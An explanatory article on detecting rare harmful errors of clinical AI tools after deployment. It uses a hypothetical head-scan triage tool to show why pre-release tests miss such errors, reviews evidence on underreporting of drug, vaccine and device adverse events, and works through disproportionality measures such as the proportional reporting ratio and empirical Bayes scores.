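# Detecting rare harmful errors of clinical AI after deployment

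## What counts as a rare harmful AI error, and why do tests before release miss it?

Clinical AI systems are machine-learning programs that inform or carry out diagnosis, triage, treatment or documentation. Some look for disease on scans, some predict which patients will deteriorate, and others draft clinical notes. The law treats only some of this software as medical devices. Developers usually test a system before release on stored cases with known answers. These tests measure common errors fairly well, but an error that occurs once in tens of thousands of uses will probably not appear in them, and clinicians and patients are then the first to encounter it.

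Surveillance after deployment means looking for rare harmful errors while a system is in use. Drug regulators have long done this for medicines, where it is called pharmacovigilance, and much of the vocabulary used for AI comes from their work and from research on patient safety.

### Errors, incidents and harm

Patient-safety researchers used to give the same words different meanings. One survey found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) sets out 48 agreed terms for a World Health Organization program and explains the core ones using the example of a blood transfusion. Connecting a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line is an error. If a colleague notices before the blood flows, the event is a near miss. If the blood flows but happens to be compatible, the event is a no-harm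 incident. If the patient dies of a reaction, it is a harmful incident, or adverse event. The same terms fit an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a head scan |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A planned action goes wrong, or the plan itself was wrong | The tool marks a scan with a bleed as clear |
| Incident | An event or circumstance that caused unnecessary harm to a patient, or could have | Any of the three outcomes below |
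| Near miss | An incident that did not reach the patient | The radiologist spots the bleed and treatment starts on time |
| No-harm incident | An incident that reached the patient without discernible harm | Treatment starts late, but the patient recovers fully |
| Harmful incident | An incident that resulted in harm | The bleed grows during the delay and disables the patient |

The software's output is the same in all three outcomes, which differ only in what people did next and how the patient fared. Counting only injuries therefore discards much of the evidence about the software. US and EU regulators set their own legal thresholds for the events that companies must report.

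Surveillance can be passive or active. Passive surveillance depends on spontaneous reports, which people send when they notice something. *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), drug safety guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines these reports as unsolicited communications that do not come from a study or other organized data collection. Active surveillance tries to count every adverse event through a continuous, planned process, such as reviewing medical records at selected hospitals. According to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the FDA considers passive reporting on medical devices inadequate by itself because reports arrive late, lack information or never arrive.

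### A hypothetical head-scan tool

A hypothetical triage tool checks computed tomography (CT) scans of the head, which are cross-sectional X-ray images, for bleeding inside the skull. It moves scans with suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's work list and leaves the scans it clears in their usual order. A dangerous miss occurs when the tool clears a scan with a bleed.

The tool processes 1,000,000 scans a year at 200 hospitals, or 5,000 per hospital if the scans are evenly spread. The accepted rate is one dangerous miss per 100,000 scans, or 10 a year. After the manufacturer installs an update, the rate rises to one in 20,000, or 50 a year. One miss in five injures a patient, so injuries rise from 2 a year to 10.

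Real tools miss far more. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated a commercial bleed detector on 61,704 consecutive head scans from US veterans' hospitals. Of the bleeds that radiologists reported, the tool flagged 1,192 and missed 384, a sensitivity (share of bleeds found) of 75.6%. These figures exclude 3,383 scans on which the tool returned an error message, according to the dataset's description (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*). In the remaining 58,321 scans, the tool missed about one bleed per 152 scans. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies of other tools and hospitals in routine practice that found higher sensitivities, from 92% to 98.1%.

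Detecting errors as common as those in the veterans' data takes no special methods, because a test on fewer than 500 ordinary scans would very probably show at least one. The hypothetical rates would fit a much better tool, or one narrow kind of error in a weaker tool, such as missing large bleeds that any radiologist would recognize.

### What a test without a single miss can prove

Suppose the developer tests the updated tool on 3,000 scans and finds no dangerous miss. The true rate could still be above zero, just as a new operation that has gone well so far may still carry risks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the statistician Hanley's rule of three for estimating how high such a rate could be. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval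 for its probability is about 3/n. For 3,000 scans, that limit is about 1 in 1,000.

Let p be the chance of a dangerous miss on any one scan, and assume the scans are independent.

1. The chance of no miss in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
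3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of 3,000 scans finds no dangerous misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is one in 1,000. At the tool's yearly volume, that result is compatible with up to 1,000 dangerous misses a year, twenty times the number that the faulty update causes.

The same formula gives the chance that the test finds no misses in 3,000 scans. At the faulty rate of one in 20,000, that chance is (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. At the accepted rate of one in 100,000, it is about 97%. A clean result is nearly as likely for the bad version as for the good one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

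At the faulty rate of one miss in 20,000 scans, the developer needs about 60,000 scans, or three times 20,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The 200 hospitals together produce that many in about three weeks, while a single hospital would need 12 years. Few published tests come close to that size. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, found 32 studies of commercial software for detecting brain bleeds, ranging from 102 to 58,321 scans. The manufacturers of the 19 tools reviewed disclosed no internal validation studies, so they may have run larger tests that outsiders cannot check.

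A developer can shorten the test by filling the test set with known bleeds, because a scan without a bleed cannot produce a dangerous miss. In the veterans' data, 2.7% of scans contained a bleed. At that rate, one miss in 20,000 scans equals one miss in 540 bleeds, so about 1,600 scans with bleeds can replace 60,000 ordinary ones. This reduction is a good reason to build such test sets, but they work only if their bleeds resemble the ones the tool will miss. If the update fails on images from a new scanner model, a collection assembled before hospitals bought that scanner will not reveal the fault, however many bleeds it contains.

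### Why the errors stay hidden in use

Once the tool is in use, the 60,000 scans accumulate quickly and the misses occur, but people may still not recognize them, partly because the tool usually causes harm by influencing somebody's decision. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them at Google, 2026) judges safety by what a user might do or fail to do after reading an output, whether or not the output is accurate. In the head-scan example, a delay harms the patient. The chart shows a busy night and a scan that a radiologist read late, so staff may see no reason to suspect the software. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary patient-safety reports can capture the harm but rarely have a place for the tool's input, output or model version.

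A wrong output also looks like a right one. The veterans' tool returned an error message on 3,383 scans, which made those failures obvious, but its results for the 384 missed bleeds looked like those for any other cleared scan. Researchers could count these misses only because radiologists had read the same images and reported the bleeds. When both the tool and the radiologist overlooked a bleed, the researchers counted the tool's result as correct, although these shared misses are the most likely to injure someone.

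*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers 36 publicly documented incidents involving AI systems in general. Nineteen set off no automatic alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual review or complaints. Ordinary monitoring caught all four infrastructure failures, such as outages, at once or with some delay, but 62% of the 13 safety and compliance failures set off no alert. The sample is small, and because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found, the true share of silent failures may well be higher.

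Software repeats the same fault at every hospital that uses it, so each hospital sees only a small share of the errors. A careless clinician makes mistakes in one department, where colleagues may notice a pattern. The faulty update causes 50 misses a year across 200 hospitals, or one per hospital every four years. If the misses fall at random, about 156 hospitals have none in the first year, 39 have one and only 5 have two or more. Even a hospital that thoroughly investigates its single miss has little reason to think it was more than bad luck. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds a level of review above the individual case. At this level, senior clinicians and safety teams look for repeated or widespread harm, both on a schedule and after events such as software updates.

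Updates make the problem worse because they can change a tool's behavior overnight while its name and screen stay the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists four sources of such shifts: changes to the model, its instructions, its connected tools, and the record templates it takes as input. A hospital can change the templates itself without touching the AI. Developers can rerun a fixed set of old cases after each change, which will catch the return of a known failure but gives little information about new ones. Mui and colleagues add that investigators sometimes cannot reproduce an output afterwards, so a clinician who suspects an error may be unable to demonstrate it.

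### Drift, and why average accuracy can stay the same

Performance can also change without any update. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in clinical practice or in the model that alters how a system performs. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patient demographics, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure among the causes. It notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can supply a baseline but were not designed to predict behavior in a changing environment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes growing evidence that clinical AI tools lose performance over time through drift.

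Tracking accuracy after release works for common errors but not for rare dangerous ones. The faulty update increases dangerous misses fivefold, but this adds only 40 misses per million scans and lowers overall accuracy by 0.004 percentage points. For a tool that is right about 92% of the time, chance alone moves measured accuracy by about one point either way in a sample of 3,000 scans. Over a full year's million scans, chance still moves it by about 0.05 points, more than ten times the effect of the update. If the same update also removed 1,000 false alarms a year, overall accuracy would rise despite the added misses.

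Accuracy is a poor guide here because bleeds are uncommon and the measure gives every error the same weight. The veterans' tool was 91.7% accurate but missed a quarter of the bleeds. A program that cleared every scan would have been 97.3% accurate on the same data. Accuracy can also make a tool look worse when it has been adjusted to miss fewer bleeds. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a bleed detector tuned to avoid false reassurance, and 99.2% of the scans it cleared were free of bleeding. The tuning caused more false alarms, and overall accuracy tended to be lower than in the first version, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would have favored the version with less protection against missed bleeds.

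Averages over several diseases or patient groups also hide changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked their model's AUROC, a score for how well it ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, averaged over the 14 conditions it looked for. The average stayed nearly flat through the first wave, although a statistical comparison of the images and outputs with earlier ones detected a change after a delay. The model may have recognized the conditions as well as before, so this result alone does not prove that any errors went unseen. Stronger evidence comes from their simulations, in which they changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites. The averaged scores moved by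 less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were the most sensitive to the change.

Averages can also hide poor performance in particular patient groups. *RISED* (2026), a proposed method for testing clinical AI before release, cites research in which underrepresented groups received systematically worse predictions while the overall metrics showed no problem. Monitoring outputs instead of accuracy does not fully solve this. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* warns that a classifier's output probabilities can remain nearly stable under changes that later cause failures in a subgroup, and that many detectable changes in the images are harmless.

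## How much harm ever gets reported?

An error appears in a surveillance database only if someone recognizes it and reports it. The reporting rate is the share of events that are reported. Researchers measure it by counting the same events more thoroughly, often from medical records, and checking how many were also reported. They have done this for drugs, vaccines and conventional medical devices, which are the best available guide to the rate for clinical AI.

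### Drugs and vaccines

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for adverse drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported to a local, regional or national system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported in some settings. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions. In nineteen studies that each covered a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

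Reporting rates can differ widely even for severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, where 4% of cases were reported to the national program. At one Australian center, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions in 81 patients. These reactions are hard to overlook, so the gap probably reflects local reporting habits more than whether clinicians noticed them.

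The reporting rate also varies between drugs. Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, divided the number of reports in the FDA's drug database by estimates of how many people used each drug, and compared the result with the frequency expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, between 0.01% and 44% of the expected events were reported, depending on the event. For biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, the share ranged from 0.002% to more than 100%. A true reporting rate cannot exceed 100%, so in those cases either the expected number was too low or people reported events that the drug had not caused.

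Vaccines allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can count the same event after several products. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) compared reports from the US national system with rates from a network of health organizations that links vaccination records to patients' later diagnoses. They also cite earlier estimates for polio, bowel obstruction and rash.

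| Event | Vaccine | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |
| Intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | 2009 pandemic influenza | 76% |
| Anaphylaxis | Six other vaccines | 13–27% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder | 2009 pandemic influenza | 15–55% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal influenza | 12% |
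| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |

People were about three to six times as likely to report a case of anaphylaxis after the pandemic vaccine as after other vaccines, even though the reaction is equally dramatic after any of them. Miller and colleagues suggest that official efforts to promote reporting during the pandemic may explain this. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after the same vaccine, the reporting rate was 55% among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages, perhaps because the military had its own reporting policy. Some of these percentages are based on very few cases, with only five reports behind the military figure, so the overall spread matters more than the exact values.

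### Medical devices in hospitals

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device during 1984. The hospitals described 1,176 problems, 99% of which never reached the FDA. They told someone outside the hospital about roughly half, usually the manufacturer or distributor and mostly by word of mouth. They were no more likely to do so when a patient had been injured, and reported fewer than half of those cases. Staff often repaired or replaced the device, which solved the problem locally but didn't warn other hospitals.

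This survey predates the rules that required manufacturers, and later hospitals, to report certain events, so 99% is not a current estimate. Some events still went unreported after the rules took effect. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals where it already knew of serious device events, according to RAPS (2016), an association of regulatory professionals. *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*, by KFF Health News, describes one of these hospitals, where test results had linked a patient's infection to 14 others caused by contaminated endoscopes. The patient died, and the hospital did not tell either the FDA or the manufacturer. Jeffrey Shuren, the agency's head of devices, wrote that some hospitals did "limited to no reporting" and that staff often did not know the requirements, in remarks quoted by KPBS (2016). The inspections show how reporting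 can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because the FDA chose hospitals with known problems.

Surveys of staff also suggest that many device problems go unreported. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* surveyed 297 nurses at one academic hospital. Of the 198 who had experienced a sudden device malfunction, only 44 (22%) had ever reported one. The share of malfunctions reported is probably lower, since a nurse who reported once may have seen several. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 surveys of health workers, all but one from India. About 94% agreed that reporting device events improves patient safety, but only 17% had reported one, and 42% did not know that a national program existed.

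Hospitals can report much more when a regulator works with them directly. A follow-up to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) describes MedSun, an FDA network of more than 350 health care facilities. Hospitals in the network submit an average of about 7.5 reports each per year, compared with 0.045 per hospital before the network. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the follow-up gives no period for the earlier figure and participating hospitals may differ from the rest. The share of events that hospitals reported is also unknown, because nobody counted the unreported ones.

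Even a few reports can be useful. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* (Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues, 2023) found only 85 reports from health professionals in ten years and placed 61% of them in the lowest quality category. Yet about two thirds of the reports had an important effect on the manufacturer's surveillance, because they added to its knowledge of a risk or triggered a corrective action.

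All these estimates depend on how complete the second count is. *Surveillance of medical device-related hazards and adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Samore, Evans and Lassen, 2004) searched for device problems with several methods, including computer flags, discharge codes and work logs, and found very few problems with more than one method. A study that relies on a single method will miss events that also went unreported, so the true reporting rate may be lower than its estimate.

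### Why people do not report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed reasons why doctors do not report drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers extended the list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorted the findings of 65 studies under these headings.

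| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognizing a reaction, or not knowing what to report or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that products on the market are already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
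| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to establish the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Having no report form at hand | 34% | 37% |
| Legal fears | Worry about being drawn into a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |

The percentages in the third column are shares of studies, not of clinicians, so 86% does not mean that nearly all clinicians are ignorant of the rules. The reasons were also self-reported, and in one survey only 16% of those invited replied. Still, the ranking barely changed when García-Abeijon and colleagues kept only the higher-quality half of the studies. Age, sex and profession had little influence. For devices, *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* adds fear of punishment and uncertainty about what to report, although most of its 30 studies concerned other health technologies.

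Several of these reasons are understandable. A doctor who sees one odd case, cannot prove the cause and expects no response has some reason to spend the time on the next patient instead of on a report. In the survey of 297 nurses, only 31 had received feedback from their superiors about reported events.

### What raised reporting in trials

The Cochrane review *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) found 15 studies of ways to get health professionals to report more. The best-supported method was a 30-to-60-minute teaching session, in a workshop or by telephone, plus a reminder card and a report form. In five randomized trials, groups that received it sent about three times as many reports as those that did not (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). Reports of serious reactions rose by a similar factor. Reports of unexpected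 reactions, which matter more for surveillance because they can reveal new harms, rose nearly fivefold.

Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Four of the five trials took place in the same 15 groups of Portuguese hospitals, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate trials would. None of the 15 studies measured false reports, so some of the increase may have been noise.

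Making reporting easier may also help. In one trial, adding questions about drug reactions to a standard discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports. Letters and emails to staff were estimated to increase reports by 28%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of more than half to nearly a fourfold increase. The evidence was equally weak for financial incentives and for electronic records that link to a report form.

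The threefold increase is an average over 13 to 16 months. In one of the trials, Figueiras and colleagues (*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2006) taught physicians between March and July 2004 and followed them for 13 to 16 months. García-Abeijon and colleagues say the increase shrinks with time, so they recommend that hospitals repeat the sessions. Even before it shrinks, a threefold increase would raise reporting from 6% to only 18%.

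### Four steps from an event to a report

For an event to become a report, someone must notice it, link it to the product, judge it worth reporting and send the report. The reporting rate is the product of four shares:

reporting rate = noticed × linked × judged reportable × sent

Each share applies only to the events that passed the step before. If half the events pass each of the four steps, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A rate as low as Hazell and Shakir's median can therefore occur even if no single step fails disastrously. A remedy that raises one share from 50% to 100% only doubles the rate, and teaching people how to send a form does nothing for errors that nobody noticed.

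A US government study examined how much patient harm of all kinds gets reported. Inspectors at the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found harm events in the records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes how they then asked the hospitals about 266 of these events. Hospitals had not captured 49% in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. They had captured the remaining 94 events, about 35%. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, rules required an outside report for 15 of the 94, and hospitals sent five, which is about 2% of the 266 events. The figure is low partly because the rules required few reports, but hospitals also did not send two thirds of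 those required.

The reporting studies cover drugs, vaccines, conventional devices and general hospital harm, so any comparison with AI at each step is an inference.

**Noticed.** The share of harms that anyone notices is probably lower for AI than for drugs. A patient who develops a rash two days after starting a new pill has a new symptom and a recent change to suspect. A patient whose bleed grows while the scan waits in the queue can suspect only the condition that brought them to the hospital. In 20% of the responses explaining missed events in the OIG study, staff reportedly could not tell the harm from the patient's underlying condition (OR Manager, 2025). The head-scan tool's errors are easier to notice than those of software that works without a human reader, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan the tool clears and will usually find the bleed. But to recognize the error,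 the radiologist must also notice that the tool had cleared the scan.

To report that a product caused harm, someone must first link the harm to the product. Patients usually know which pills they take, and the chart lists them. But they may not know that software sorted their scan, and neither may the doctors who treat them later. Vaccine reporting has a similar problem. Miller and colleagues suggest that reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome are scarce partly because the neurologists and intensive care doctors who treat it do not give vaccinations and may not know that the patient had one. Likewise, a neurosurgeon who operates on an enlarged bleed may not know that a triage tool sorted the patient's earlier scan.

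Logs could reverse this disadvantage. If the software records every scan, the tool's output and the model version, and the hospital keeps those records, staff can find out within minutes what the tool did. No equivalent record shows what a drug did inside a particular patient. Logs could also raise the first share, because a program can compare the tool's outputs with radiologists' findings and list the disagreements. This comparison is active surveillance, although staff may still report what it finds. Someone has to set up the logging and the comparison, and the logs will not help the neurosurgeon if only the vendor can open them.

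Clinicians may not judge an AI error reportable. They expect a bleed detector to miss some bleeds, so one miss may look normal even when it is part of a new pattern. They may also regard a late reading as human error, since a radiologist was responsible for the diagnosis. GAO found that hospitals were more likely to report a device problem outside the hospital when they blamed the manufacturer, for example for a design flaw, than when they blamed a user. If clinicians treat AI errors the same way, the share judged reportable will be lower for AI errors than for drug harms. Uncertainty about whether the software legally counts as a device would reduce that share further. But clinicians who distrust AI may report its mistakes more readily than they report harm from a familiar drug, and it is hard to predict which attitude will dominate at a given hospital.

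Sending the report is the step where clinical AI has its best chance of doing better than drugs. A developer can place a report button beside the result that attaches the output, the time and the model version, which would remove much of the work that clinicians give as a reason for not reporting. The discharge-form trial supports the general idea, but the evidence on links in electronic records is weak, so a button alone may change little. In GAO's survey, hospitals were also likely to report problems outside the hospital when the device was under warranty or a service contract. AI vendors that provide continuing support may receive reports for the same reason, but those reports would go to the vendor first, and the regulator might never see them.

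The reporting rate is probably lower for an AI tool without usable logs than for a typical drug. Suppose that half of events pass each of the four steps for a drug, but only a quarter of AI errors pass each of the first two. The reporting rate then falls from 6% to 1.6%. If logs made the link to the tool certain and the other shares stayed at half, the rate would rise to 12.5%. These shares are only illustrative, but they indicate that a hospital could gain most from logs that link errors to the tool.

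### What 6% would mean for the head-scan tool

After the faulty update, the hypothetical tool makes 50 dangerous misses a year and injures 10 patients. At a reporting rate of 6%, the 200 hospitals together send about 3 reports of misses a year. They send 0.6 reports of injuries on average, and if reports arrive at random, there is a 55% chance that a whole year passes without one. Before the update, 10 misses a year would have produced 0.6 reports on average, so the update adds about 2.4 reports a year, spread over hospitals that may not know about each other's cases.

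The true number of events is hard to estimate from the number of reports, because reporting rates vary widely. If hospitals report 6% of events, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports, so 3 reports would mean about 50 misses. That estimate is correct here only because the example assumed the 6% rate. The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's results implies reporting rates from 2% to 18%, so 3 reports could mean anywhere from 17 to 150 misses. Half of the studies fell outside that range.

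Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the reporting rate were known to be exactly 6%, a count of 3 reports would be compatible with anything from about 10 misses a year, the accepted rate before the update, to 146 (95% confidence interval). A count of zero is worse, because correcting it for underreporting still gives zero, and the injuries in the example would produce no reports in more than half of all years.

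The correction factor also changes over time and between products. If hospitals train their staff and reports triple from 3 to 9, multiplying by the old factor would give an estimate of 150 misses when the true number is still 50. If two vendors' tools have the same error rate but only one has a convenient report button, that tool will appear more dangerous. Some reports will also describe errors the tool did not make, and the factor multiplies those too. A correction factor is defensible only when someone has measured it for the same tool, the same kind of error and the same period. Measuring it requires an independent count of the errors, which a hospital could use directly instead.

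## What can comparisons among reports show?

Because reporting rates are uncertain, drug regulators often compare reports with other reports instead of estimating the true number of events. If missed findings make up 30% of the reports about one imaging tool but only 5% of the reports about similar products, the difference should be investigated. This comparison, known as disproportionality analysis, needs no count of patients or scans, because both percentages come from the report database. For the same reason, its result describes the reports and is only indirect evidence of harm to patients.

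### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about imaging software, and 40 of them are about a product called tool A. An analyst sorts all 1,000 reports by product and problem.

| | Missed finding | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 12 (a) | 28 (b) | 40 |
| Other imaging software | 48 (c) | 912 (d) | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of missed findings among tool A's reports by the share among all other reports:

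[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (12/40) ÷ (48/960) = 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed this measure on the UK's database of suspected drug reactions. Their minimum criteria for a signal were three or more cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product and the problem were unrelated. If they were unrelated, chance would produce a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. Tool A's value is about 43, well above the minimum.

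The reporting odds ratio compares missed findings with other problems, instead of with all reports:

(a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (12 × 912) ÷ (28 × 48) ≈ 8.1

The two ratios are nearly equal when the problem makes up a small share of each product's reports. They differ here because missed findings account for almost a third of the reports about tool A.

A third approach compares the observed count with an expected count. Tool A accounts for 4% of all reports, so if product and problem were unrelated, it should also account for about 4% of the 60 missed findings, or 40 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4. The observed count of 12 is five times as high. This ratio is lower than 6 because the totals include tool A's own reports.

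### Why small counts need shrinking

In a large database, most combinations of product and problem have few or no reports, so their ratios of observed to expected reports are unstable. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports and one arrives, the ratio is 100, even though that one report could be a mistake. A database with thousands of products and problems will contain many high ratios that result from chance or error.

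Shrinkage pulls ratios based on little data toward 1. The information component does this by adding one half to both counts before taking a logarithm, in the version described in R Project's *Information component*, a page of statistical software documentation:

log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 ÷ 2.9) ≈ 2.1

A value of 0 means that the observed and expected counts are equal, and each additional unit doubles the ratio. One report against an expected 0.01 now gives a ratio of 2.9 instead of 100. With 100 reports against an expected 1, the raw ratio is also 100, but it shrinks only to 67. Analysts usually look at the lower end of the information component's 95% interval, and one or two reports are never enough to raise that above 0. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) introduced the measure for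 the World Health Organization's drug database, which held nearly two million reports and gained about 35,000 every quarter, too many for an expert panel to read closely.

The empirical Bayes score uses the database itself to decide how much to shrink. DuMouchel proposed it in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) for tables with millions of cells, most of them containing 0 or 1. It works in three steps:

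1. For each pair of product and problem, assume that the observed count varies randomly (as a Poisson variable) around λ × E. E is the expected count and λ is the true reporting ratio.
2. Estimate from all pairs together how λ varies across the database. DuMouchel used a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers.
3. Combine that overall distribution with the pair's own count to obtain a range of plausible values for λ. The score is their geometric mean, and analysts usually act on the lower 5% limit.

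R Project's *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2023) analyzes reports about dietary supplements and similar products. For one vitamin product, a single report of an event had an expected count of 0.0003, so the raw ratio of observed to expected reports was 3,356. The empirical Bayes score was 2.6, with a lower limit of 0.5. Of the 17,189 product-event pairs in the data, 131 had a lower limit of 2 or more, and 26 of those involved the same weight-loss product.

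| Measure | Result for tool A | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | 6.0 | At least 2, with three or more reports and chi-squared of at least 4 |
| Reporting odds ratio | 8.1 (95% interval 3.9 to 17) | Lower limit above 1 |
| Information component | 2.1 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.8) | Lower limit above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes score | About 4.1 (lower limit 2.2) | Lower limit of at least 2 |

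The last result uses the overall distribution from the supplement data, so a real database of imaging reports would give a somewhat different score. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* lists the thresholds for the last three measures. Researchers often also require at least three reports for every measure, as in *Adverse drug reaction signal detection via the long short-term memory model*. All these thresholds are conventions. FDA staff adjust theirs to the severity of the harm and of the disease, so a cancer drug has a different threshold from an acne drug.

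Shrinkage reduces false alarms but also holds back some real signals. A single report with complete logs showing that a tool missed a very large bleed may justify an investigation by itself, but it would barely affect any of these measures.

### When unequal reporting cancels out

Some products and some problems attract far more reports than others. Much of this inequality disappears from the odds ratio. Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of events in the four cells, including all those that nobody reported. Four factors determine how many of them become reports:

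- r is the general reporting rate.
- p is an extra factor for any problem with tool A.
- e is an extra factor for missed findings with any product.
- k is an extra factor that applies only to missed findings with tool A.

The reported counts are then a = r·p·e·k·A, b = r·p·B, c = r·e·C and d = r·D. Putting them into the odds ratio gives:

(a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (r·p·e·k·A × r·D) ÷ (r·p·B × r·e·C) = k × (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

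The factors r, p and e appear equally often in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel and only k remains. van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) derived this result in slightly different notation in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*. Because these factors cancel, the odds ratio can be useful even if people report only 6% of events, provided that the reporting rate does not depend on the particular pair.

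The next table applies different reporting habits to the tool A example. The true numbers of events are the same in every row.

| Change in reporting | Tool A: missed / other | Other software: missed / other | Proportional ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 28 | 48 / 912 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Staff report every problem with tool A three times as often | 36 / 84 | 48 / 912 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
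| Staff report missed findings twice as often for all products | 24 / 28 | 96 / 912 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Staff report only tool A's missed findings three times as often | 36 / 28 | 48 / 912 | 11.3 | 24.4 |

In the third row, the proportional ratio changes but the odds ratio does not, so the odds ratio is more robust to reporting habits that affect one kind of problem. The change in the last row distorts both ratios.

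Reporting habits tied to a particular pair of product and problem are common. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss, which doctors rarely report after chemotherapy because patients accept it as part of cancer treatment. Doctors report it relatively often after terbinafine, an antifungal drug that many people take to improve the appearance of their nails. A report button beside an AI tool's result could create the same kind of bias, since staff would probably use it more for wrong results than for crashes or slow loading. Publicity about one tool's missed bleeds would also affect how often staff report that error for that tool.

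An analyst can at least calculate how large the bias would have to be to explain the whole odds ratio. For tool A, k would need to be about 8. Van der Heijden and colleagues used this reasoning for the painkiller diclofenac and severe allergic reactions. The odds ratio was 10.8, and they thought selective reporting alone was unlikely to have produced such a strong association.

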